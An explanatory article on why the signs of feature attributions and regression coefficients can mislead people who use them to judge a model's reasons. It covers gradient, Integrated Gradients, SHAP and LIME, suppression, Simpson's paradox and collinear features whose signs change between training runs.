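# Why signed feature attributions can mislead overseers about a model's reasons

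## What the sign of an attribution means

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the inputs. If the output is a predicted risk of heart disease, for example, the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol each receive a number. The size of the number represents how much the input mattered, and the sign represents which way. Most readers take a plus to mean that the input counted for the output and a minus to mean that it counted against it. Researchers also apply these methods to the internal parts of neural networks, such as single neurons or larger components.

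An overseer is a person or system that uses explanations to judge whether a model acts for acceptable reasons. It may be a doctor with a diagnostic tool, a bank's auditor, or an engineer testing a language model before release. The overseer usually sees a chart for one decision, with bars on one side of zero for features that counted for the decision and on the other side for those that counted against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache in green, as support for the prediction, and "no fatigue" in red, as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

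Practitioners rely heavily on the sign. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 19 of them called the direction of a feature's contribution a critical piece of information. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their professional users to interpret the outputs, a duty that applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027.

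Statisticians have long known that a regression coefficient can have the opposite sign to the real influence, and attributions for neural networks can go wrong for the same reasons and for some new ones. Whether a sign is right depends on the question, and readers use the same sign to answer at least three: whether raising the feature would raise the output, whether the feature's actual value pushed the output above or below some reference point, and whether the feature is associated with, or even causes, the outcome in the world. The way a method computes an attribution determines which of these questions readers can use it to answer.

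### How the methods arrive at a number

Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the single number to explain, such as a risk score. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the slope of the output as feature $i$ rises a little and everything else stays fixed. Its sign is the local direction of the model's response. For a linear model the gradient is just the coefficient, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat it as the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a deep network.

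People who debug linear models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, to see how much that term added to the prediction. The same step for a network gives gradient times input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient describes the effect of adding more of an input, but multiplying it by the input describes where the present total came from. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that yield a capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so any additional money should go into the second investment. But if the investor originally put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000.

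Both quantities use the slope only at the input itself, so they can miss a feature's effect altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though the feature accounts for the whole increase.

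Their remedy starts from the observation that people who blame something for an outcome implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The method therefore needs a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for "without it". For images this might be a black picture, and for a table of patients or borrowers it might be the average case. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and sums the gradient on the way:

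$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example above, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the rise in the output.

This agreement is no accident. With any number of features, the terms $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path, so integrating them recovers the whole change:

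$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states it more generally for a set of baseline inputs, where the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over that set. Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets certain reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, then offers its own characterisations.

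Shapley values divide the total differently. They come from game theory, where they share out a joint payoff among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on them. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time. Before any of them is known, the best summary of the output is its average over the data, the "base value". Each new feature moves the expected output up or down. How far it moves can depend on what came earlier, so the Shapley value averages the movement over all possible orders:

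$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when the model has only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. When features are correlated, analysts must also choose whether to fill in the missing ones from a marginal or a conditional distribution, and the choice can change the result.

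Two complete methods can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be changed gives each feature one half, because the minimum rises only when the second feature is changed, and each feature is second in half of the orders.

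LIME, the method behind the flu example, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It represents the input as a list of parts that are either present or absent, such as the words in a text. It then switches parts off at random, runs the original model on each altered version, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results, with more weight on versions close to the original:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

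In this formula, $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many terms. The fitted coefficients are the attributions, and they are not guaranteed to satisfy completeness.

### One bar, three questions

Suppose a bank's model scores the risk of default and gives income a weight of −2. The bank measures income in standard deviations from the average applicant's, so 0 means an average income. Leaving the other features aside, the model is $f(x) = -2x$. An applicant with an income of −1 has a score of 2, and the score at the baseline of 0 is 0.

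| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of −2x | −2 |
| Gradient times input | (−1) × (−2) | +2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | (−1 − 0) × (−2) | +2 |
| Shapley value, average income 0 | (−2) × (−1 − 0) | +2 |
| LIME, with "off" setting income to 0 | 2 − 0 | +2 |

The applicant's chart has a bar of +2 next to the word "income". Raising the income would lower the score, so an overseer who concludes that the model penalises high incomes has it backwards. The bar means that this applicant's low income pushed the score 2 points above the score of an average earner. For any linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's rule gives the attribution as the weight times the feature's value minus its mean, or weight × (value − mean). The attribution therefore has the same sign as the weight only when the value is above the mean. In the same model, an applicant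 with an income of +1 gets a bar of −2.

LIME's +2 depends on the on/off representation. A linear fit to the income figure itself would have a slope of −2, so an overseer has to know which one the chart shows. The difference is easy to overlook with yes-or-no features. If the baseline is "no bankruptcy" and the applicant has had one, switching the feature on is the same operation as comparing with the baseline. The flu chart avoids the problem by including the value in its red label, "no fatigue". If the label had been "fatigue", a doctor might have thought the model treats fatigue as a sign of not having flu.

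Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for complete methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive attribution does not in general imply that increasing the feature will increase the output. This matters to a borrower who wants to know whether a better credit score would reduce the predicted risk of default. Günther and colleagues describe how a doctor might make the same mistake. In a model of heart disease, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and patients aged 53 have values around zero. The doctor might infer that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. But in one of their examples, an individual's predicted risk falls when only age increases, even though the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, possibly including chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age alone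 doesn't show those changes.

The doctor's comparison works for additive models, which are sums of separate functions of one feature each. In these models, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, and the difference between two SHAP values for the same feature is exactly the change in the prediction from changing that feature. The income model is additive. Its SHAP values are +2 at an income of −1 and 0 at an income of 0, and this fall correctly shows that more income means less predicted risk. Even here, the direction comes from comparing two values, not from the sign of one bar.

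The sign of an attribution is even weaker evidence about the world. In the bank's model, neither the −2 nor the +2 establishes that low earners default more often, let alone that a raise would prevent a default. The model learned the weight from training data, and the weight may have the wrong sign. Yet readers easily move from claims about the model to claims about the world. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which presents a detector of viral misinformation, introduces a positive SHAP value as a push towards the verdict "misinformation", which is a claim about the model. In long texts, a high score for narrative turning points almost always came with a positive value, and the paper calls this consistent with the role that theory gives to escalating stories in misinformation. This claim about misinformation itself needs further evidence, because the same pattern could appear if the false texts in the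 training set merely happened to come from more dramatic sources.

Some researchers want attributions to describe the data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) interprets a positive Shapley value as a sign that higher values of a feature tend to occur with higher values of the real target. The paper warns that a negative value is harder to interpret, because the feature may actually lower the target or may be a suppressor, a variable that helps prediction by removing noise from another one. A bar chart of attributions looks the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes reading attributions as causes as a pervasive failure. One claim they collected from applied papers is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. For the applicant above, that claim predicts that the score would rise by 2, when it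 would actually fall by 2.

Günther and colleagues point out that a doctor who only wants to know whether to trust the model doesn't need to consider the world outside it. But judging whether the model's reasons are acceptable requires comparing them with some knowledge of the world, which the attribution cannot supply.

### Attributions inside a network

In a language model, the computation between input and output is often more interesting to explain than the inputs, and attribution methods can be applied to it with little change. Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, an extension of Integrated Gradients that assigns credit to the neurons of a hidden layer. As with Integrated Gradients, the credits add up to the output minus the baseline output.

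A network produces a logit, or raw score, for each possible answer, and a final step turns these logits into probabilities. The sign of an attribution can depend on whether it is computed for a logit or a probability. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a component that adds 1 to the "yes" logit and 3 to the "no" logit raises the "yes" logit but lowers the probability of "yes". For this reason, many researchers explain the difference between two logits.

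Most language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each piece. Every layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it. Attention heads are the components that copy information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. Because the results add up, researchers can split a logit into a signed share for each head, apart from a rescaling step near the end. They can also compute attributions for meaningful directions in the activations. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a small number of active units. Each unit corresponds to a direction, called a sparse autoencoder feature, that often matches a recognisable concept, such as a particular city or an apology.

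Researchers can test such shares by setting a feature or an activation to a chosen value and recording how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Activation patching substitutes the value from another run of the model, such as one on the same sentence with a different name. An intervention measures a real change in the output, but its meaning depends on the values chosen. In the bank's model, changing income from −1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, so income made a positive contribution. Raising income slightly from −1 also lowers the score, so the local direction is negative.

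## How regression coefficients get the wrong sign

The bank's weight of −2 for income could be a coefficient from a linear regression on its past loans. The sign of that coefficient would depend on which borrowers are in the bank's records and which other features the analysts included. With too little suitable data, chance can give the estimate the wrong sign. Even with unlimited data, adding a feature can change the sign from positive to negative, because the coefficient then reflects a comparison between borrowers who are alike in that feature too. The new coefficient may be closer to income's real influence or further from it.

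### Collinearity and chance

Suppose the bank predicts its losses from two features, a borrower's total debt and monthly repayments. People who owe more usually repay more each month, so the two features are strongly correlated, which statisticians call collinearity. To separate the effect of debt from that of repayments, the analysts need borrowers whose debt is unusually high or low for what they repay, and the records contain few such borrowers.

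Some algebra makes this exact. Let $e_i$ be the part of borrower $i$'s debt that remains after predicting debt from the other features, and let $y_i$ be the loss. The least-squares coefficient of debt is $\sum e_i y_i / \sum e_i^2$. If the errors in $y$ are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this coefficient is $\sigma^2 / \sum e_i^2$. For any feature $j$, write $s_j^2$ for its variance among the $n$ borrowers and $R_j^2$ for the share of that variance that the other features predict. The sum $\sum e_i^2$ then equals $(n-1)\,s_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)$, so

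$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,s_j^2} \times \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-R_j^2)$ is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the other features carry no information about feature $j$, and it grows without limit as $R_j^2$ approaches 1.

Suppose there are 101 borrowers, the features are standardised, the errors are normal with a variance of 1, and debt and repayments both have a true coefficient of 0.2. The first fraction is then 1/100, and $R_j^2$ is the squared correlation between the two features.

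| Correlation of the features | Variance inflation factor | Standard error | Chance of a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 | 39% |

At a correlation of 0.95, the bank would need roughly ten times as many borrowers to bring the chance of a wrong sign back down to 2%.

When the estimated coefficient of debt is too high, that of repayments is usually too low, because the data determine their sum much more precisely than either one alone. At a correlation of 0.95, the true sum is 0.4 and its estimate has a standard error of only 0.10. The two estimates are therefore almost never both negative, but one of them is negative in about 53% of samples. The model still predicts well for ordinary borrowers, whose debts and repayments rise and fall together, so accurate predictions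 are no evidence that the signs are right.

Collinearity doesn't bias the estimates, which average 0.2 over many samples. An analyst can tell from the large standard error not to trust any single estimate. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, only about one sample in 200 gives an estimate far enough below zero to pass the usual test of statistical significance. But an overseer who sees only the fitted weights, or attributions computed from them, doesn't see the standard error.

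Measurement error makes collinearity worse in a way that a larger sample can't fix. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* discusses a podcast about muscle and longevity. In a model with both muscle size and muscle strength, strength significantly predicted mortality and size did not, so the speakers tentatively concluded that strength was what mattered. The paper argues that size and strength are so closely correlated that this result could arise because one was measured more reliably than the other, even if size had the greater effect.

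### Suppression

With two standardised features, the three correlations among the features and the outcome fix both coefficients:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{Y1} - r_{Y2}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{r_{Y2} - r_{Y1}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

Here $r_{Y1}$ and $r_{Y2}$ are the features' correlations with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. The denominator is always positive, so the sign comes from the numerator, which starts with a feature's own correlation with the outcome and subtracts what its link with the other feature would produce. If all three correlations are positive and feature 2 has the weaker link with the outcome, its coefficient turns negative when

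$$r_{12} > \frac{r_{Y2}}{r_{Y1}}.$$

Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, work through the possible cases with $r_{Y1}$ fixed at .44:

| $r_{Y2}$ | $r_{12}$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .33 | .00 | .44 | .33 | Independence |
| .33 | .60 | .38 | .10 | Redundancy |
| .10 | .60 | .59 | −.26 | Negative suppression |
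| .00 | .60 | .69 | −.41 | Classical suppression |
| −.20 | .60 | .88 | −.73 | Reciprocal suppression |

In redundancy, the most common case, the features overlap, so each coefficient shrinks but keeps its sign. Only negative suppression reverses a sign. In the table's example, this happens when the correlation between the features exceeds .10/.44, or .23, and the actual correlation is well above that, at .60. In classical suppression, a feature with no correlation with the outcome gets a negative coefficient. In reciprocal suppression, both coefficients grow and keep their signs.

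The features in these examples are only moderately correlated, with a variance inflation factor of about 1.6. With 1,000 observations, the coefficient of −.26 would be more than seven standard errors below zero. A significance test is a good guard against sign reversals that collinearity produces by chance, but it would confirm this one.

A regression can give weight to a feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome. For example, an employer might predict job performance from applicants' test scores and the hours they spent practising for the test. If the score reflects both ability and practice, performance depends only on ability, and able applicants practise no more than others, then practice is uncorrelated with performance. But subtracting the effect of practice from the score gives a better measure of ability. In Nickerson and Brown's classical case, adding the second feature raises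 the explained share of the outcome's variance from 19% to 30%.

The negative coefficient on practice is correct for prediction because, of two applicants with equal scores, the one who practised less is probably more able. It does not show that practice makes people worse at the job, or that the model relies on that assumption. Neural networks can also use suppressors, and their explanations can be misread in the same way.

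A suppressor may also have a real effect. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes* gives an example with two types of dietary fat, one harmful and one beneficial. People who don't believe that fat is dangerous eat more of both, which produces a correlation of .48 between the two intakes. If higher outcome scores mean worse health, and the harmful fat has an effect of .50 and the beneficial one an effect of −.24, then the correlation of the beneficial fat with bad health is −.24 + .48 × .50, which is zero. A regression with both fats recovers the −.24. An analyst who dropped the beneficial fat because of its zero correlation would miss its protective effect and underestimate the harmful fat's effect as .38 instead of .50.

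Even specialists can confuse classical and negative suppression. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated the birth weight, current weight and blood pressure of 1,000 men. Birth weight had a correlation of .11 with blood pressure, but its coefficient was −.21 when the model also included current weight. They explained this as classical suppression. Nickerson and Brown point out that classical suppression requires a correlation of zero, not .11, and that the example is negative suppression.

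They also reject the claim that Lord's paradox is the same phenomenon. That paradox concerns two ways of studying change, such as the change in students' weight over a school year. Some analysts use the gain as the outcome, and others use the final weight and adjust for the initial weight. Using the gain fixes the coefficient of initial weight at 1, so the two analyses can disagree without any suppression. Readers should therefore check that two opposite signs belong to the same outcome before treating them as a reversal.

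### Simpson's reversal

In Simpson's paradox, an association found in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subgroup. Nickerson and Brown illustrate the reversal with kidney stone data that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. The data cover open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture.

| Successful operations | Open surgery | Puncture |
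|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than puncture on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Each treatment's overall success rate is an average weighted by its share of small and large stones. Small stones, which are easier to treat, made up 77% of the puncture cases but only 25% of the open operations.

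The suppression formula gives the same result. If the puncture method, small stones and success are coded as 1 and their opposites as 0, the correlation with success is .06 for the puncture method and .20 for small stones, and the correlation between the method and stone size is .52. Since .52 is greater than .06/.20, or .30, the coefficient of the puncture method must turn negative when stone size is added to the regression. Nickerson and Brown give its new value as −.23, but their formula yields about −.07 for these counts. A coefficient of −.07 means the puncture method's success rate is about 5 percentage points lower, in line with the gaps of 4 and 6 points within the two stone-size groups.

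Nickerson and Brown conclude that Simpson's reversal and negative suppression are equivalent in tables of three yes-or-no variables. Knaeble and Dutter (2015) qualify this in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, proving that Simpson's paradox always implies a reversed coefficient, but that a coefficient can reverse without Simpson's paradox. The paradox requires the opposite sign in every subgroup, whereas the coefficient reflects only a kind of average over the subgroups. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most departments. People often call this Simpson's paradox, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because women's rate wasn't higher in every department.

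Knaeble and Dutter also derive a way to rule out reversals. When analysts add a single variable $u$ to a regression of $y$ on $x$, a positive coefficient turns negative exactly when

$$r_{ux}\, r_{uy} > r_{xy}.$$

A weak association is therefore easy to reverse. If a feature's correlation with the outcome is .10, adjusting for a third variable that has correlations of .32 with both of them is enough to change the sign. Strong associations are much harder to reverse. Across 155 countries, Knaeble and Dutter found a correlation of .91 between an index of human development and average cholesterol. Meat consumption had correlations of .82 with the index and .81 with cholesterol. The product of those two correlations is .66, which is less than .91, so adjusting for meat can't reverse the sign. A related test showed that adjusting for any combination of meat, milk, eggs, fish and animal fat couldn't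 reverse it either.

The same reasoning played a part in the debate over smoking. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued that a hidden factor could explain the link between cigarettes and lung cancer only if it was at least as strongly associated with the disease as cigarettes were, and nobody had found such a factor.

Analysts who add several variables to a regression have to assess them together. Knaeble and Dutter construct a case where two variables each have almost no correlation with the feature or the outcome, but adding both to the model reverses the sign of the feature's coefficient. Checking possible confounders one at a time would miss this.

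These reversals also require a link between the third variable and the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a large randomised trial breaks that link because each treatment group contains about the same mix of patients. *Factorization of the Partial Covariance in Singly-Connected Path Diagrams* (Peña, 2020) shows that the paradox is also impossible in linear models where no two variables have more than one path between them. In the kidney-stone data, two paths connect treatment and success, one direct and one through stone size.

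### Which sign is causal

For the kidney stones, the adjusted sign is the better guide to what the operations do. The size of a stone plausibly affected both the choice of operation and the chance of success. A common cause like this is a confounder, and it creates an association between treatment and success that has nothing to do with the merits of the treatment. To remove it, analysts can work out what would happen if both operations had the same mix of stones:

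$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

$do(X)$ means setting the treatment by intervention instead of observing it. Of the 700 patients, 49% had large stones and 51% had small ones. Weighting the success rates for each stone size by these shares gives an overall rate of 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture method, the reverse of the unadjusted figures. This calculation assumes that stone size is the only common cause.

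Adjustment also depends on accurate records. Random errors in the recorded size would weaken its correlations with both treatment and success, so adjustment would remove less of the confounding. If recorded and true size correlated below about .73, the adjusted coefficient would still favour the puncture method. A coefficient can therefore have the wrong sign even when the model includes a measure of the right confounder.

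Adjustment isn't always an improvement, however. Return to the example of negative suppression, where a feature has a correlation of .10 with the outcome and a coefficient of −.26 after adjustment for a third variable. Assume that there are no other common causes. The same three correlations fit at least three different causal stories:

| Role of the third variable | Effect of the feature on the outcome |
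|---|---|
| Common cause: it affects both the feature and the outcome | −.26 |
| Mediator: the feature affects it, and it affects the outcome | +.10 in total, made up of −.26 directly and +.36 through the mediator |
| Collider: both the feature and the outcome affect it | +.10 |

Adjusting for a common cause of the predictor and the outcome corrects the sign of the predictor's coefficient, but adjusting for a collider, which is a variable they both affect, makes the sign wrong. If the variable is a mediator, the sign is right either way, but it describes the total effect without adjustment and the direct effect with it.

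The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates mediation with birth control pills, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. A woman who wants to know whether the pill will raise her overall risk needs the total effect, so researchers shouldn't adjust for pregnancy. They should adjust for it if they want to isolate the effect of the chemical. An overseer faces the same choice when a model includes both a feature and its consequences, such as a person's education and later income.

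Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two others both affect, can also give a coefficient the wrong sign. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have either a high income or an excellent credit history, and that income and history are unrelated among all applicants. Among the approved, anyone with a low income must have an excellent history, so the low earners may well default less often than the high earners. If they do, a model trained on approved borrowers without their credit history will learn that a high income raises the risk of default, even if it actually lowers it. Approval is the collider, and the bank has conditioned on it because it has no repayment records for the people it rejected, which an overseer could not see from any column in the data.

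The test score in the hiring example is also a collider. Ability and practice both raise it, so holding it fixed creates a negative association between them. This association gave practice its minus sign.

Computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. These variables must not be effects of the feature, and together they must block every path between feature and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature. Adjusting for a common cause blocks such a path, but adjusting for a collider opens a path that the collider had blocked. Analysts need a diagram of what causes what to apply the rule, and they cannot get one from correlations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any data from a model with a common cause could also have come from one with a mediator.

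Many studies have found a link between low birth weight and high blood pressure only after adjusting for adult weight. Tu and colleagues point out that adult weight may be a mediator, since smaller babies tend to become smaller adults. If so, adjusting for it gives a misleading estimate of the total effect. But some unmeasured factor, perhaps genetic, might affect both birth weight and adult weight, and then the adjustment could be justified. Both explanations fit the observed correlations equally well, so a larger study of the same three variables wouldn't show which sign is correct.

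Researchers still disagree about how much of Simpson's paradox confounding explains. Pearl argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) that the paradox shows why causal considerations are necessary. On Pearl's account, people find it surprising because they read the success rates as effects. If a treatment really raises the chance of recovery in every subgroup, and doesn't change who belongs to which subgroup, it must also raise the chance overall. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some cases of the paradox don't involve confounding. If they are right, a reversal alone doesn't show that the unadjusted sign was confounded.

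### How often signs reverse

Estimates of how often reversals occur range from under 2% to more than three quarters. The lowest comes from the statisticians Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, who in 2009 studied random cell probabilities in tables with three yes-or-no variables, like the kidney stone table. Xu (2014), in *An Analysis of the Mathematical Structure of Simpson’s Paradox with Applications*, gives their result as 1.67% of tables, or about 1 in 60. This rate counts only full cases of Simpson's paradox, where the association in both subgroups has the opposite sign to the overall association.

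A predictor's coefficient can have the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. Kock (2015), in *How likely is Simpson's paradox in path models?*, puts the probability of this reversal at 12.8% for random models with two predictors and one outcome. A rough calculation gives almost the same number. If the three correlations are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the product of the other two is larger in size than the predictor's correlation with the outcome a quarter of the time. The product also has the same sign as that correlation in half of those cases, so the coefficient's sign is reversed in one case in eight. This is only an approximation, because some of these combinations couldn't occur in real data. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that strong and weak correlations are equally likely.

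*Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification* (Patel, Burford and Ioannidis, 2015) counted sign reversals in real data. It estimated the association between mortality and each of 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables from an American health survey. Each association was estimated with every possible combination of 13 adjustment variables, giving $2^{13}$, or 8,192, estimates per variable. For 31% of the variables, the 1st and 99th percentiles of these estimates had opposite signs. One form of vitamin E, for instance, appeared harmful with some adjustments and protective with others.

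This definition requires at least about 80 estimates on each side of zero, so it leaves out variables whose sign changed in only a handful of models. But it includes variables with no real association with mortality, whose estimates could fall on either side of zero by chance. Tierney, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery*, also considered statistical significance when they examined 39 associations between habits or traits, such as smoking and sugar intake, and indicators of heart health, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. For 30 of the 39, they found at least one significant estimate in each direction. Only the association between alcohol and blood pressure had no conflicting results.

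The choice of adjustment variables often made an identifiable difference to the sign. In the same study, adjusting for phosphorus intake and adjusting for vitamin B12 intake gave significant associations of opposite sign between calcium intake and bone density. Models of smoking and blood pressure tended to give a negative association when they adjusted for education and a positive one when they adjusted for body weight. But two significant estimates of opposite sign are easy to find among thousands of models. Some of the models may also have adjusted for mediators or colliders, which a careful researcher would have left out.

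The share of negative estimates can vary widely within a single study. *Periodontitis and Systemic Disease* reports how the association between gum disease and cardiovascular disease varied with the choice of adjustments, in models that all included age and sex. The estimate was negative in 50.3% of the models for mild gum disease, 5.6% for moderate and 29.3% for severe. If gum disease simply became more harmful as it got worse, one would expect the severe form to have the most consistent sign, but the moderate form did.

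These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they are shares of different things. Pavlides and Perlman counted tables of random numbers, Kock counted random models, and Patel and colleagues counted actual health variables. The definitions also differ in strictness, since Simpson's paradox requires the opposite sign in every subgroup, while a coefficient can reverse without that. The number of adjustments tried matters too, because a variable that keeps its sign after one may reverse after another. Patel and colleagues gave each variable 8,192 chances to reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about the low rate for random tables, since researchers with real data can usually divide people into subgroups in many ways.

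None of these rates measures the share of coefficients with the wrong causal sign. When adjusting for a confounder reverses a sign, the new sign may be the right one. A variable can also have the wrong sign in all 8,192 models if every model omits the same confounder.

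## Collinear features and signs that change between training runs or methods

A least-squares regression has a single best set of coefficients unless one feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Neural networks usually have many solutions that fit the same data about equally well, and the random values at the start of training help determine which one training reaches. If two features are collinear, these starting values can determine which feature gets credit for a prediction, and sometimes whether a feature's attribution is positive or negative. Retraining a model on the same data may therefore change its explanations even if its predictions stay the same.

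### Two identical features

Suppose a bank's records list each borrower's debt twice, once in dollars and once in euros at a fixed exchange rate. After the analysts standardise the two columns, both contain the same number $x$ for each borrower. The bank trains a linear model, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the loss $L$ is half the average squared error, its slope is the same for both weights:

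$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - (w_1 + w_2)\,x)\,x\big].$$

Each step therefore adds the same amount to both. Their sum changes until it fits the data, but their difference, $d = w_1 - w_2$, keeps its random starting value. If the data require a sum of 1, training ends at

$$w_1 = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

One of the weights is negative exactly when the starting difference exceeds 1 in size. For example, weights that start at 0.9 and −0.5 end at 1.2 and −0.2. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the risk depends on its standard deviation:

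| Standard deviation of the starting weights | Runs that end with a negative weight | Pairs of runs that rank the features differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 50% |

The feature that starts with the larger weight always ends with the larger weight, so each feature is equally likely to rank first, however small the starting weights are. But when the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, both final weights are positive in practically every run, so an unstable ranking is not evidence that the signs are unstable.

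A weight is more likely to have the wrong sign when the differences between starting weights are large compared with the features' joint effect. If the data required a sum of only 0.2, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 would produce a negative weight in 16% of runs. Extra copies also increase the risk, because they divide the same effect into smaller parts. With ten identical features, a required sum of 1 and the same standard deviation, each weight has about a 15% chance of being negative, so a typical run has one or two negative weights.

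An overseer would not detect the problem by checking accuracy or completeness. The model with weights of 1.2 and −0.2 makes the same predictions as a model with two weights of 0.5, and for a borrower with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, its attributions correctly add up to 1. The minus sign is also correct about the model, since raising the second column alone would lower the output. That would matter if a faulty data feed later changed one column without the other. But an overseer would be wrong to conclude that the model treats debt as a good sign.

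Real features are rarely identical, so one particular difference between the weights does fit the data best, but gradient descent can be very slow to find it. For two standardised features with a correlation of $\rho$, the sum of the weights approaches its best value $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as fast as the difference. At a correlation of 0.99, this ratio is 199. When the error in the sum has shrunk to 1% of its original size, the error in the difference is still at 98%. If the bank stops training at that point, the result is much the same as with identical features.

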